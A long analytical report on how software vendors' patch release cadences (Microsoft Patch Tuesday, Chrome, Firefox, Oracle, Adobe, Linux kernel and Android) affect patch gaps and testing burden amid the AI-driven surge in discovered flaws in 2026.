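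The SANS Institute's *Microsoft's New Patching Models Will Cause Havoc for NERC Registered Entities*, written for power companies, objected that if one component of the package causes a problem, the company has to either live with the problem or go without all the other fixes. Microsoft has since reduced this problem with Known Issue Rollback, which reverts one faulty change and leaves the rest of the update in place. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes the feature as a way to keep security protections while fixing the fault.

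### What a finished fix risks by waiting

Livingston worked out that a fix finished on 10 November 2003 would ship the next day, while one finished on 12 November would wait until 9 December. He put the average wait at about two weeks. Second Tuesdays are four or five weeks apart, so if Microsoft finishes fixes at a steady rate, the average wait is a little over 15 days. With weekly releases it would be three and a half days.

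None of this wait counts towards the patch gap, because Windows is closed-source. A monthly interval is therefore much safer for Windows than it would be for Firefox.

The remaining danger is that somebody else finds the same flaw while the fix waits. If 5.7% of secret flaws are rediscovered each year, the rate that Lbath and colleagues cite, the chance of a flaw being rediscovered during a 15-day wait is about 0.24%. Monthly batches of 100 fixes would include roughly one rediscovered flaw every four months. A batch of 1,413, the size of October 2026's, would include three or four. Some of the people who rediscover flaws will be honest researchers, but AI has probably raised the rate of rediscovery.

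### The evidence for Exploit Wednesday

Bekker wrote in 2003 that a Microsoft bulletin often started a race, with IT departments hurrying to install the fix and hackers hurrying to reverse engineer it. The race predates the monthly schedule, which made its start predictable. "Exploit Wednesday" is a nickname for the day after the monthly release, when attackers supposedly strike with exploits built from Tuesday's fixes.

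In the laboratory, an exploit by Wednesday, the day after Microsoft releases its fixes, is now realistic. The slowest of Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits took under six hours. There is less evidence from real attacks, and Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026) provides the closest. Microsoft knew of no attacks on the flaws it fixed in June. May had looked similar, but several of May's flaws entered the US catalogue of exploited flaws within days of release. That is consistent with attackers using the fixes to build exploits, although the catalogue doesn't show whether they had studied the fixes.

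If there is a wave of attacks after each monthly release, it involves few flaws. By mid-October, only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared in the US catalogue of exploited flaws in 2026, while Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000, according to Krebs (2026) in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Of the roughly three catalogued each month, attackers were usually already using one or two when the fixes came out, which leaves perhaps one or two a month that they could have learned about from the fix.

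Dustin Childs, who now reviews each release for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, expects this number to grow. *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) quotes him as saying that there were few zero-days because AI is better at reversing patches than at attacking closed-source software directly. If he is right, attackers have moved from zero-days to n-days. This is plausible, but Childs gave no count of n-day attacks to support it, and in September he had told readers that active exploits were not yet rising with the number of flaws, according to CyberScoop.

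### The record months of 2026

In April, Microsoft said that AI had not yet significantly increased the number of flaws being found, though it credited one to an Anthropic researcher using Claude, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. In May, Microsoft wrote in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that it had found a greater share of the flaws itself, many with AI, and that releases would keep growing for some time.

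The jump came in July. By then, Microsoft had built a system in which several AI models examine Windows program files and debate each suspected flaw. A second system then tries to prove that the remaining ones are real before an engineer sees them.

Published totals differ for every month, usually by little. For September, Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, quoted roughly 972, Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026) gives 973, and Harper (2026), in *Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening*, gives 974. Larger differences depend on what people include:

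- Browser flaws. Rapid7 left 360 of them out of its June figure of 200. They had become so numerous that Microsoft stopped listing flaws in Chromium, which its Edge browser is built on. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 219 flaws.
- Online services. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counts 621 flaws, some of them in services that Microsoft repairs itself, while Krebs on Security (2026) counted 570.
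- Other companies' code. Microsoft's own figure for November was 1,093, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*. Otto counted 1,094, probably because of one flaw in a third-party library, which Security NEXT's *MS、月例更新で脆弱性1000件超に対応* (2026) lists separately.

*Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the highest November figure, 1,235. The higher total is hard to explain because Muncaster's numbers for the three most common kinds of flaw differ from Security NEXT's by at most one. The extra flaws may be browser flaws that Muncaster did not sort by kind. November was not a record on either count, since October had 1,413.

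The monthly batch stopped growing for a time in August 2026, when Action1 counted 398 flaws in *Patch Tuesday August 2026 Updates* (2026) and The Stack counted 421 in *Security teams are feeling the pressure of AI-powered bug disclosure*. In *The December 2026 Security Update Review*, Childs (2026) counted 1,329 for December.

| Month in 2026 | Lower count | Higher count | Flaws under attack at release |
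|---|---|---|---|
| June | Rapid7: 200 | Microsoft: 219 | 0 |
| July | Krebs on Security: 570 | Zero Day Initiative: 621 | 2 |
| August | Action1: 398 | The Stack: 421 | 1 |
| September | Schneier: 972 | Harper: 974 | 2 |
| October | Harper: 1,413 | – | 1 |
| November | Greig: 1,093 | Muncaster: 1,235 | 1 |
| December | Childs: 1,329 | – | 2 |

Childs puts the total for 2026 at just over 6,600, compared with 1,250 in 2020, the previous record year. Nearly nine in ten of the 2026 total came after June. The last column hardly changed, so either attackers were not using most of the newly found flaws or nobody noticed that they were.

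Microsoft credits AI with much of the increase but gave no percentage in its notes of May and July. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* that Microsoft was averaging around 100 fixes a month a year earlier. About 90% of November's fixes are therefore extra, which is a rough upper limit on AI's share. AI can't account for all of the extra fixes, because Microsoft also reports that more outside researchers are taking part. But AI is finding important flaws, including the only one in November's batch that attackers were already using, which a researcher using Claude found in the email program Outlook.

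Schneier expects the counts to rise further and then fall as the models run out of flaws to find. The counts fell and then rose again over October, November and December, so the lasting fall he expects has not clearly begun.

### Hiding one fix among a thousand

A Patch Tuesday batch includes few ordinary changes that would make a fix harder to spot. Microsoft says in a post on its monthly updates that the Tuesday release contains no new features.

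Microsoft's release note for the batch gives each flaw's component, a severity score, a coded description of how an attacker would reach it, and an estimate of how likely exploitation is. Administrators need this information, but attackers can sort the same list. Childs found that a worm could use 17 of December's 1,329 flaws, because an attacker can reach them over a network without a password or any action by the user. Someone who wants to write a worm can use the list to narrow the search to those 17.

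A larger batch protects each fix a little if attackers' budgets stay the same. Xiao and colleagues spent about $15,700 trying to exploit 21 Windows fixes, or roughly $750 per fix. November's batch had 726 Windows flaws, so trying them all at that rate would cost about $540,000, compared with about $50,000 for a batch of 70. But this estimate assumes that every flaw is like the ones in that test, and an attacker who needs only one exploit has no reason to try them all.

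The same growth makes the batch harder to install. Suppose one fix in 500 breaks a program that a company depends on. An update with 70 fixes then has about a 13% chance of breaking something, and one with 726 has about a 77% chance. No machine needs all 726, since they cover many versions and components of Windows. But a company's updates now contain many more changes than they did a year ago, and the company has the same month to check them.

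Zack Finstad of Logically, which manages other companies' computers, said the firm might have to give up some of its usual testing, install the updates and "deal with the fallout that comes out afterwards" (Alspach, 2026, *Microsoft’s Gigantic AI-Fueled Bug Disclosure Signals New Era For Security*). An executive at the security company Qualys told The Stack that, for the first time, leaving systems unpatched seemed riskier than having a patch bring down a service.

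Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra advises installing the 26 fixes in the US catalogue first. A company can do this across products, for example by updating its Exchange email server before Office, but not within Windows, where all the fixes arrive in one package. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) recommends choosing which machines to update first instead of which fixes to install first.

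### What Microsoft has changed so far

Microsoft was still releasing fixes monthly as of 8 December 2026. In its May note it called Patch Tuesday "our predictable rhythm" for software that customers run themselves. Its cloud services have no fixed patch day because Microsoft can repair them at any time, often without customers doing anything.

The biggest practical change is hotpatching, which installs updates without a restart. Microsoft first used it on its Azure cloud servers. By July 2026 Microsoft was also offering it for servers outside its cloud and, through an update service called Windows Autopatch, for companies' Windows 11 machines. Hotpatching doesn't cover every month, so these machines still need an occasional restart. It saves time only after an update is released, so a fix finished the day after Patch Tuesday still waits four or five weeks.

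Microsoft now also lets companies test part of the batch early. In the fourth week of each month, it offers an optional preview of the ordinary improvements planned for the next Patch Tuesday, without the security fixes, which stay secret until release. Companies have two weeks to test these improvements. That leaves less to test on release day, though a batch of more than 1,000 fixes may still need a lot of testing.

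Microsoft has also warned customers to expect more fixes outside the schedule. On Sunday 6 December, two days before Patch Tuesday, it published details of an Exchange flaw that attackers were already using, and a temporary protection for customers to apply. Childs called the early notice "quite an unusual step". The permanent fix was still not ready that Tuesday, so no release schedule, monthly or weekly, would have helped those customers.

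Microsoft's advice to customers has changed most. In 2003 it presented the month between releases partly as time for testing. By 2023 one of its stated principles was that nobody should have to stop work to test an update rigorously before installing it. Its recommended settings for Autopatch now delay security updates by less than three days, according to myITforum.

### Oracle's quarter and Adobe's fortnight

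Oracle, whose databases and business software many large companies run, has traditionally released its security fixes four times a year. In July 2026 it fixed 1,449 flaws in one day, which The Stack called an industry record at the time. That total was larger than Microsoft's for July mostly because it covered three months. It averages about 480 flaws a month, fewer than Microsoft fixed in July.

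With a quarterly release, a finished fix waits about six and a half weeks on average. At the same rediscovery rate as before, outsiders would find about ten of Oracle's 1,449 flaws during that wait. But a company that can rarely shut down its main database has to plan for only four dates a year instead of twelve. If Microsoft had released quarterly, its customers would have received more than 3,800 fixes in one batch at the end of 2026.

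In July 2026 Adobe instead moved from one planned release day a month to two, the second and fourth Tuesdays. The Zero Day Initiative praised this as a way to break up a very large release. The average wait for a planned release falls to about eight days, the batches are about half the size, and administrators still know the dates in advance.

### The case for and against the second Tuesday

People who want to keep the monthly day can point out that, with closed code, more frequent releases would create more patch gaps without shortening them. A company that needs a week to test and install each update now spends 12 weeks a year doing so, and with weekly releases it would always be testing or always be behind. A shared date also lets administrators deal with several suppliers at once, although this can now be a burden too. On 10 November they received SAP's largest ever set of fixes and 1,093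 from Microsoft.

Alan McGibbon of the security company NetSecure objected in 2003 that monthly releases simplified patching "at the expense of network security". That objection has grown stronger because attackers can now use AI too, to search for flaws that are waiting for a fix. Hotpatching has weakened the argument that batching reduces restarts, and a batch of more than 1,000 fixes is no longer easy to test in one go. TechSpective's *Microsoft's Patch Surge Is Sign to Rethink the Process* (2026) called for change because of the size of July's release, and four of the five releases since then have been much bigger.

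Of these arguments, the one about batch size seems the most persuasive for Windows. Releasing twice a month, as Adobe does, would halve the batch and the wait. It would also add 12 rounds of testing a year, which would be little extra work for a company with automatic updates and hotpatching but a lot for a factory.

If Microsoft tried to satisfy both by sending fixes weekly to customers who want them and monthly to everyone else, attackers could sign up for the weekly updates too. They could compare the updated files with the old ones to find the flaws, and would have up to a month to use them against customers who had chosen to wait.

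## What happened when Chrome and Firefox shortened the interval?

Unlike Windows fixes, fixes for Chrome and Firefox are public before they ship, so a shorter release interval narrows the patch gap. Google has shortened its interval in several steps since 2019, and Mozilla shortened Firefox's in 2026.

### Exploits written before the update

In April 2019, a researcher at the security company Exodus Intelligence noticed a recent change to V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The developer's message mentioned only a mistake in how V8 labels a list of values, and Google had blocked access to the bug report, but the fix still revealed enough to build an exploit before most users received the update. In *A window of opportunity* (2019), the researcher wrote that attackers had anywhere from a couple of days to weeks in such cases.

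István Kurucsai, also of Exodus, described another case that September. Developers had fixed a serious V8 flaw in August, but users would not receive the fix until Chrome 77 came out on 10 September, according to the press report *Security researchers expose another instance of Chrome patch gapping*. Researchers call attacks that exploit this delay patch-gapping.

Google then shortened the wait, and Kurucsai and Vignesh Rao tested again in February 2020 whether patch-gapping was still practical. They spotted a fix among the public changes and wrote exploit code, which was already public when Google shipped its update, according to Vumetric's *Mind the gap* (2020). They concluded in *A Eulogy for Patch-Gapping Chrome* that an attacker could do much the same with recently fixed flaws as with zero-days. They also found that the tests developers publish with their fixes make an exploit much quicker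 to write.

In April 2021 two people published exploits for V8 in the same week. Bruno Keith and Niklas Baumstark had just won $100,000 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest by using a new V8 flaw to attack Chrome and Microsoft's Edge browser. Rajvardhan Agarwal, aged 18, studied the Chromium developers' fix and published his own exploit a few days after the contest. Google shipped the fix that Tuesday. On Wednesday a researcher known as Frust published an exploit for a different flaw, which the developers had also fixed in the public code. Google released Chrome 90 the same day without that fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploit for Second Unpatched Chromium Flaw Made Public*.

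Both 2021 exploits worked only if the attacker could also get past Chrome's sandbox. Google said it knew of reports that an exploit for the Pwn2Own flaw existed "in the wild", but this doesn't show that criminals learned of the flaw from the fix, since Agarwal's exploit was already public. The cases do show that skilled people could turn a fix into an exploit before users received the fix on a two-week schedule, without help from AI.

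### From 33 days to 15

When Exodus published its first findings, Google was releasing a new major version of Chrome every six weeks. Google responded by adding planned releases of security fixes every two weeks between major versions. The median release wait fell from 33 days in Chrome 76 to 15 days in Chrome 78, according to figures from Google's engineers in TechRadar.

Other published figures differ slightly. Google (2022) gave 35 days for Chrome 76 and an average of 18 days for later versions, a longer period than the Chrome 78 figure covers. The Record's *Another Chrome and Edge exploit published online* gives the earlier gap as six weeks, but that was the interval between major versions. The Record argued after the 2021 exploits that even 15 days was too long.

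A fix waits half an interval on average for the next planned release, so each schedule change should have cut the average wait by half the reduction in the interval.

| Start | Interval between planned releases of security fixes | Average wait for the next one | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2019 | 6 weeks | 21 days | – |
| September 2019 | 2 weeks | 7 days | 14 days |
| August 2023 | 1 week | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
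| Pilot announced in July 2026 | Half a week | 1.75 days | 1.75 days |

The 2019 schedule change accounts for about 14 of the 18 days by which the median fell. Perhaps developers also got faster at copying fixes into the Stable version. But the new median of 15 days is still about eight days longer than the average wait when releases come every two weeks. Testing and copying the fix probably took most of those eight days, and releasing more often would not have removed them.

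Google moved to weekly releases with Chrome 116 in August 2023. It said it treats every critical or high-severity flaw as if attackers will use it, because it can't know which ones they will, according to BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security* (2023). Each further halving of the interval shortens the average wait for a release by half as much as the one before. Moving from weekly releases to two a week shortens it by less than two days.

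### Major versions every two weeks

Weekly releases speed up only the fixes that developers copy into the current Stable version, and developers choose those fixes by severity. Every other fix reaches users with the next major version. On 8 September 2026, with Chrome 153, Google cut the interval between major versions from four weeks to two.

*Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) compares Chrome's old and new schedules. Google prepares each major version from a separate copy of the code, called a branch. Under the old schedule, it made the branch 29 days before the release, so a fix that just made the branch waited 29 days and one that just missed it waited 57. Under the new schedule, these waits are 22 and 36 days, and the average falls from 43 days to 29.

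Half of that saving comes from the shorter interval, and the other half from a week less of preparation for each version. Google used to allow 15 days between making the branch and settling on the final version, and now allows eight. After that, two weeks still pass before everyone can have the new version, and for most of that time only a small share of users run it.

Some companies that build on Chrome dislike the two-week cycle. BlogGeek.me's *Chrome moves to a 2 week release cycle*, written for developers of video-calling services, warned that their testing window had been cut in half. The window for each version shrank by less than that, because the public test version, Beta, now comes out 20 days before the release instead of 27. But developers have twice as many versions to test, and the next Beta appears before the current version is released.

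### What the release notes record

In July 2026 Google explained how AI models help it go from triaging a flaw to releasing a fix in one to two days. By March, Google had received more reports of flaws in 2026 than in all of 2025. A person used to need 5 to 30 minutes or more to triage each one. An automated system now discards duplicates, tries to reproduce each flaw and sends it to the right developer. AI agents then propose several fixes, another agent compares them, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result.

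Google's release notes give the date each flaw was reported, so readers can work out how long each fix took. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for 6 October covers Chrome 155 and lists four critical flaws. The notes for Chrome 156 on 20 October, its first update on 27 October, Chrome 158 on 17 November and its first update on 23 November list another 17. For these 21 flaws, the median time from report to release was 17 days, with a range of 5 to 87 days.

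Google's one to two days is therefore probably how long the work takes when nothing has to wait, or how long the most urgent cases take. The 17 days don't measure the wait for release either, because the notes don't give the day each fix became public. If developers spent most of those 17 days working on the fix, attackers may have had only a few days to read it before release.

Xinyang Ge, a researcher at Anthropic, reported 15 of the 21 critical flaws, and Google credited Claude with helping on seven of them. Google found five and OpenAI's security team found one. If one researcher with a strong model can find that many, others with similar models may find some of the same flaws before the fixes ship, even without reading them.

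The notes also show that most security fixes still arrive with the major versions. Chrome 155 had 247, and two smaller updates over the next two weeks added 37 and 10. Chrome 156 had 353, and its first update added 52. Chrome 158 had 204, and its first update added one. The schedule of branches and test versions matters more than the weekly updates for fixes that wait for a major version.

Google was not routinely releasing security fixes twice a week by the start of December. It released the two smaller updates to Chrome 155 within days of each other, but the first update to Chrome 156 came seven days after that version's release, and the first update to Chrome 158 came six days after its release. The next update came eight days later, on 1 December (Sista, 2026, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*), when Chrome 159 would have been due on a strict two-week schedule.

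### Waiting for the restart

A Chrome fix protects users only after they restart the browser. If someone restarts Chrome every ten days, at times unrelated to the updates, a downloaded update waits five days on average. That is almost three times the 1.75 days that Google would save by releasing fixes twice a week.

Google's main answer is dynamic patching. Chrome runs as several programs, called processes, that work together. A main process controls the windows, and background processes draw web pages and handle graphics. Dynamic patching would replace the background processes one by one with updated versions while the browser stays open. V8 runs in the processes that draw web pages, so the technique should cover flaws like those the Exodus researchers used.

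Google expects dynamic patching to make a full restart unnecessary "in most cases". The description covers only background processes, so a fix to the main process would presumably still need a restart. Holwerda (2026), in *Chrome gets “live patching”*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that users can't put off a restart forever. Google described the technique as research in July, and was still developing it in late August, according to Rafa (2026) in *Strengthening Chrome Enterprise Security*.

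A simpler measure is already in use on Macs, where a program normally keeps running after the user closes its last window. Since version 150, Chrome restarts itself then if an update is waiting. Google is also looking for other times when Chrome can restart and reliably restore everything the user had open. Company administrators can set Chrome to remind employees to restart, and to force a restart if they ignore the reminders for long enough.

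### Firefox's weekly opportunities

Until May 2026, Mozilla planned one small update, called a dot release, in the middle of each four-week cycle between major versions of Firefox. In practice it shipped more, at unpredictable times, and some finished fixes still waited for weeks. In *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, Meehan (2026) announced dot releases planned for the second, third and fourth weeks of each cycle. Mozilla can skip one if too little is ready or the quality is poor.

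The weekly plan did not end unplanned updates. Firefox 152 had six dot releases instead of the planned three, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). Mozilla then shortened the interval between major versions from four weeks to two, starting with Firefox 155 on 1 September, and said it expected to need fewer dot releases.

It has continued to release about once a week. The Epoch AI researchers attacked six versions in September and October. On a two-week schedule, at most two of those could have been major versions, so at least four were dot releases.

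Firefox's release wait has probably fallen since February and March, when the median was 19 days. At that time, a fix waited an average of seven days for the next planned release. Weekly releases cut that average to 3.5 days, which alone might bring the median down to about 15 or 16 days. Any further drop depends on how quickly Mozilla tests fixes and copies them into the released version.

Mozilla has not committed to the two-week cycle. Sylvestre Ledru, a director there, called it an "experiment", according to TechSpot. People who want fewer changes can use Firefox's Extended Support Release, which adds large new features less often but still receives security fixes. Mozilla has to backport each fix to this version, whose code differs more from the newest version as it ages, so OMG! Ubuntu (2026) is a little too generous in concluding that its users don't have to choose between stability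 and safety.

### Products that ship Chrome's fixes later

Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi are built on Chromium, so a flaw in Chromium's code usually affects them too. When Google releases a fix, the makers of these browsers still have to build, test and ship their own updates. gHacks' *Google Chrome will get weekly security updates* noted in 2023 that these browsers could also benefit from Google's faster schedule, but that depends on how quickly their makers follow. In April 2021, Microsoft fixed the Pwn2Own flaw in Edge in the same week as Google. Mason and Ravichandran wrote in September 2026 that the makers of Edge and Brave had followed Google in shortening their release cycles.

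Even Google's own Extended Stable, a slower version of Chrome for companies, gets security fixes between its major versions, but some of them arrive late. On 1 December it was still on Chrome 156 (Sista, 2026, *Extended Stable Update for Desktop*), while ordinary users had Chrome 158. Two critical fixes that reached ordinary users on 6 October came to Extended Stable only in a later update that month. Another Extended Stable update in October had ten security fixes, five of which ordinary users had already received in an earlier update.

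These delays may last only a few days, but they come after the fix has been published and shipped, when attackers have the most information. Mason and Ravichandran therefore call the two-week version "the most secure choice" and recommend it for most company employees. Extended Stable still suits organisations where an untested change could stop important work.

Other products contain only parts of Chrome, such as V8 or WebRTC, the component for video calls. Google advises the makers of these products to update V8 every week without checking which fixes the new version contains. For WebRTC, where security flaws are less common, they can follow the release notes and update when necessary. Google recommends using code from Chrome's Stable version, because newer code may contain more security flaws that developers remove before release.

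Chrome also depends on other people's fixes. It includes about 1,700 components that outside projects maintain, and a fix in one of them may be public for some time before it reaches Chrome. Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026) ask whoever is responsible for each component to choose a standard way of updating it this year, and Google is building a tool for the components its developers have modified. On iPhones, Chrome uses Apple's browser engine, so users have to update iOS to get most fixes.

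### Why Google tells users not to choose

Almost every Chrome update contains security fixes, and Google advises people to install each one as soon as it is available. It recommends against using the release notes to decide which updates are urgent. One reason is that Google can't see every attack, so a flaw with no known attacks may already be in use. Google also says it classes a bug as a security flaw only if it considers the bug exploitable.

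Ranking the fixes can also delay installation. On 1 December, Google published the update before the list of its security fixes. An administrator who wanted to rank the fixes before installing the update would have had to leave the browser vulnerable while waiting for the list.

Google suggests testing before the release instead. A company can have some employees use the Beta version to check whether its important websites still work. If Google plans a change that could break older sites, it normally provides a temporary setting that keeps the old behavior for several major versions. This gives the company time to repair its own software without postponing the security fixes.

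Google also tries to protect people who are slow to update by keeping bug reports closed until most users have the fix. It keeps a report closed for longer if the flaw is in a component that other projects use and haven't repaired yet. A report may contain a proof of concept, so this should slow down attackers who can't work from the fix alone. Closed reports did not stop the Exodus researcher in 2019, who worked from only the code and the developer's short message. AI models can now do the same, so closing the reports protects users less than it used to.

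### Have faster releases broken more?

Neither Google nor Mozilla has published figures showing whether faulty releases became more or less common as the interval got shorter. Mason and Ravichandran wrote in March that improvements to Google's process made them confident that Chrome would stay as stable as before, but they gave no measurements. Mozilla promised in May to watch the quality of its releases and adjust the schedule if necessary.

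BlogGeek.me reported that changes to WebRTC had caused problems for several services within one month. Those problems came before the two-week cycle began, so it didn't cause them. But they show that an update can harm companies that depend on Chrome's code even if ordinary browsing still works.

Mozilla's support forum gives a better idea of how much trouble releases cause users. Questions rise by an average of 30% in the first ten days after a major release, and many are about crashes, lost data or buttons that have moved. If each release still causes a rise of that size, questions would average about 11% above the normal level over a four-week cycle and 21% above it over a two-week cycle, so switching to two weeks would increase the total by about a tenth. The increase could be smaller, since Mozilla doesn't plan to ship more features overall and each release should change less.

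Mozilla is more worried about the volunteers who answer questions and translate the help pages, because they have less quiet time between releases. It has told them they don't always have to be available and prepared standard answers to the most common questions.

Shorter preparation could also let new security flaws through, since Google now has eight days instead of 15 to repair a version before finalizing it. Google has tried to compensate by having AI tools check each change as developers submit it. In May 2026, these tools stopped more than 20 security flaws from reaching users. Without comparable counts of the flaws that got through before and after September, nobody outside Google can tell whether the checks make up for the lost week.

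## What happens when Linux fixes are public before most systems have them?

Google and Mozilla write their own fixes, build the updated browser and send it to users. No single organisation does all of this for Linux. A kernel fix passes through several groups of maintainers, each with its own schedule, and outsiders can read it throughout that process. It may reach a laptop in a few days but take six months to reach a phone.

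### The route a fix takes

Kernel developers first add a fix to mainline, the newest version of the code. Mainline also receives new features, so it isn't meant for ordinary users. When a major version is ready, maintainers copy it into a stable branch, which receives only fixes. Most stable branches last two or three months. A few become long-term support (LTS) branches, which suit servers, phones and other devices that need security fixes without new features. In early 2026, the maintainers extended support for several LTS branches. Version 6.6 will now receive fixes until the end of 2027, and 6.12 and 6.18 until the end of 2028, according to The New Stack's *Long term support for Linux releases gets a new lease on life*.

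The Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* requires a fix to be "obviously correct and tested" and no longer than 100 lines, counting the unchanged lines around it. The fix must also be in mainline already. This keeps developers from repairing an old version and forgetting the new one, but it also makes the fix public before any stable release can contain it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable branches, releases them about once a week, so a fix that is ready for a stable branch waits three or four days on average.

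Most people get their kernel from a distribution, such as Ubuntu, Fedora or Android, which combines Linux with other software. *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 branches from eight distributions. Ubuntu and Debian took fixes in groups from an LTS branch and could leave some out. Amazon's version of Linux took each small LTS release whole. Arch and Fedora moved to a new major version every few months. Most distributions also copied urgent fixes straight from mainline.

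Li and colleagues measured how quickly fixes reached each Linux branch, how many arrived, and what share of mainline's new bugs came with them. The branches that took the most fixes soonest also took in many more bugs, while those that put stability first missed fixes or received them late. The cautious branches also differed a lot from one another, so some of their delay was probably avoidable.

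Maintainers also have trouble telling which fixes their version needs. The developer of a fix can add a tag naming the change that introduced the bug, and another suggesting the fix for the stable branches. Li and colleagues found that these tags mattered a great deal for getting fixes copied promptly, but that many fixes had neither.

### Half a year to a phone

Fixes often took more than two or three months to reach the long-term support (LTS) branches that Li and colleagues studied. The study covered all kinds of fixes, and security fixes may arrive sooner. Android phones then wait longer, until Google merges the LTS branch into its own kernel branches and phone makers add their drivers and build an update for each device.

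Shehada and Qian, who used AI to build Android exploits from Linux fixes, also measured how long fixes took to reach Android. An older study, *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019), compared the dates of 210 kernel fixes with those of Google's monthly bulletins on Android security flaws.

| From the Linux fix to | Source | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Android kernel branches | Shehada and Qian | Median 21.5 days where the fix had arrived; at least 71.4 days counting branches still without it |
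| Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones | Shehada and Qian | Median 181 days |
| Google's security bulletin | *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* | Mean of about 325 days |

The 181 days come from only eight combinations of a flaw and a phone, and leave out flaws that were still unfixed on the phones when the study ended, so the typical delay could be longer. The 2019 average doesn't show that Google has since become faster, because it covers the time until the bulletin instead of the update, and the individual delays varied enormously.

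Because of these delays, Pixel owners who installed every update on the day Google released it would often still have been running a kernel with a known flaw. On release day, 64.1% of the Pixel updates in the study contained at least one of the flaws that Shehada and Qian had exploited and that already had a public CVE entry. Other makers may be slower than Google, but Li and colleagues couldn't measure this because companies like Samsung don't publish the history of their kernel code.

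### A CVE number for almost everything

Only 3 of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian exploited appeared in Android's security bulletins. All 17 had CVE entries, so Google could have known about them, but the kernel's CVE list is a poor guide to which flaws are urgent.

The kernel developers deliberately make fixes public before most systems have them. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page explains that "almost any bug might be exploitable", because every other program depends on the kernel, and that developers often can't see the danger when they fix a bug. Since 2024 the kernel project has assigned its own CVE numbers, and it gives one to any fix that might affect security. It normally assigns the number only after a stable branch has the fix, so the number gives no advance warning.

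Kroah-Hartman (2026) put the average for the Linux kernel at 13 CVEs a day, or about 4,700 a year. An administrator who spent ten minutes on each would need more than two hours every day. Most would not matter, since any one system uses only a small part of the kernel's code. The kernel developers advise users to install every stable release whole instead of choosing among the fixes, because many people have tested those changes together, some problems need several fixes, and an important fix may have no CVE number by oversight.

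The developers also don't tell anyone which fixes are urgent. On 4 May 2026, Kroah-Hartman wrote on oss-security, a public mailing list on flaws in open-source software, that the kernel security team's job ends once a fix is in Torvalds's code. "We do not do 'announcements' of anything to anyone," he added.

The Linux developers' policy of not labeling fixes by urgency works well for anyone who can follow their advice to install every update. A false "not urgent" label does more harm than no label, and the developers are probably right that they would often mislabel fixes. But a phone maker that doesn't ship a new kernel every week has to choose which fixes to include, and a list with 13 new entries a day doesn't help it much.

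### What the distributions want

In a May 2022 debate on oss-security, Cascardo (2022), a developer at the Ubuntu maker Canonical who was giving a personal opinion, agreed that releasing many fixes often is good, but wrote that doing it weekly "is not feasible for everyone out there". Cascardo also described the choice a distribution faces when it learns privately of a serious flaw. If it ships that fix alone, it shows attackers that the fix is important. If it hides the fix among hundreds or thousands of others, it has little time to test them and something else may break.

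To prepare updates in time, distributions rely on linux-distros, a private mailing list where people who find flaws can warn them in advance. Nossum (2022), of Oracle, wrote that this notice had made users more secure. Nossum ideally wanted the kernel and distributions to publish the source code and finished updates at the same moment, to give attackers who comb through the code as little time as possible.

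According to Linux kernel documentation, the kernel security team will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow testing and a coordinated release. The linux-distros mailing list also had limits of 7 and 14 days when members of the oss-sec list discussed them in 2022, but that clock starts with the first message to linux-distros, even if nobody has written a fix yet. Somebody who writes to linux-distros too early can therefore use up the embargo before there is a fix to test. Under the kernel documentation's guidelines, people should wait to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

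Distributions have resisted shorter limits. When the list's administrator proposed seven days as the standard maximum, one member replied on the oss-sec mailing list that a week was already "a pretty short delay" for preparing and testing an update, and that a shorter limit would only make everyone miss the deadline.

Cascardo's message quotes Jason Donenfeld, a kernel developer, arguing that once a fix is public, attackers who read the code know about the flaw, so distributions that embargo it after that delay only the announcement. Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep such embargoes, but proposed that a public fix should not count as breaking one unless it revealed the security problem. Nossum accepted this as second best.

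Donenfeld was right about what a determined expert could learn, but Kroah-Hartman's compromise could still work as long as few people looked. Torvalds said in 2026 that after a quiet fix, "most of the time, nobody would figure out what happened" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia*).

### Copy Fail: a fix that distributions overlooked

Copy Fail is a flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the kernel security team received the report on 23 March 2026, and the fix was merged into the mainline kernel on 1 April. The flaw got its CVE number on 22 April and became public knowledge on 29 April. Within 24 hours of that, a reliable exploit was on GitHub.

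Most distributions released since 2017 were still vulnerable on 29 April, although the fix had been public for 28 days. The kernel team normally assigns a CVE number only after a stable branch has the fix, so at least one branch probably had it by 22 April. People who ran the newest kernels were already safe, but the major distributions had no update ready.

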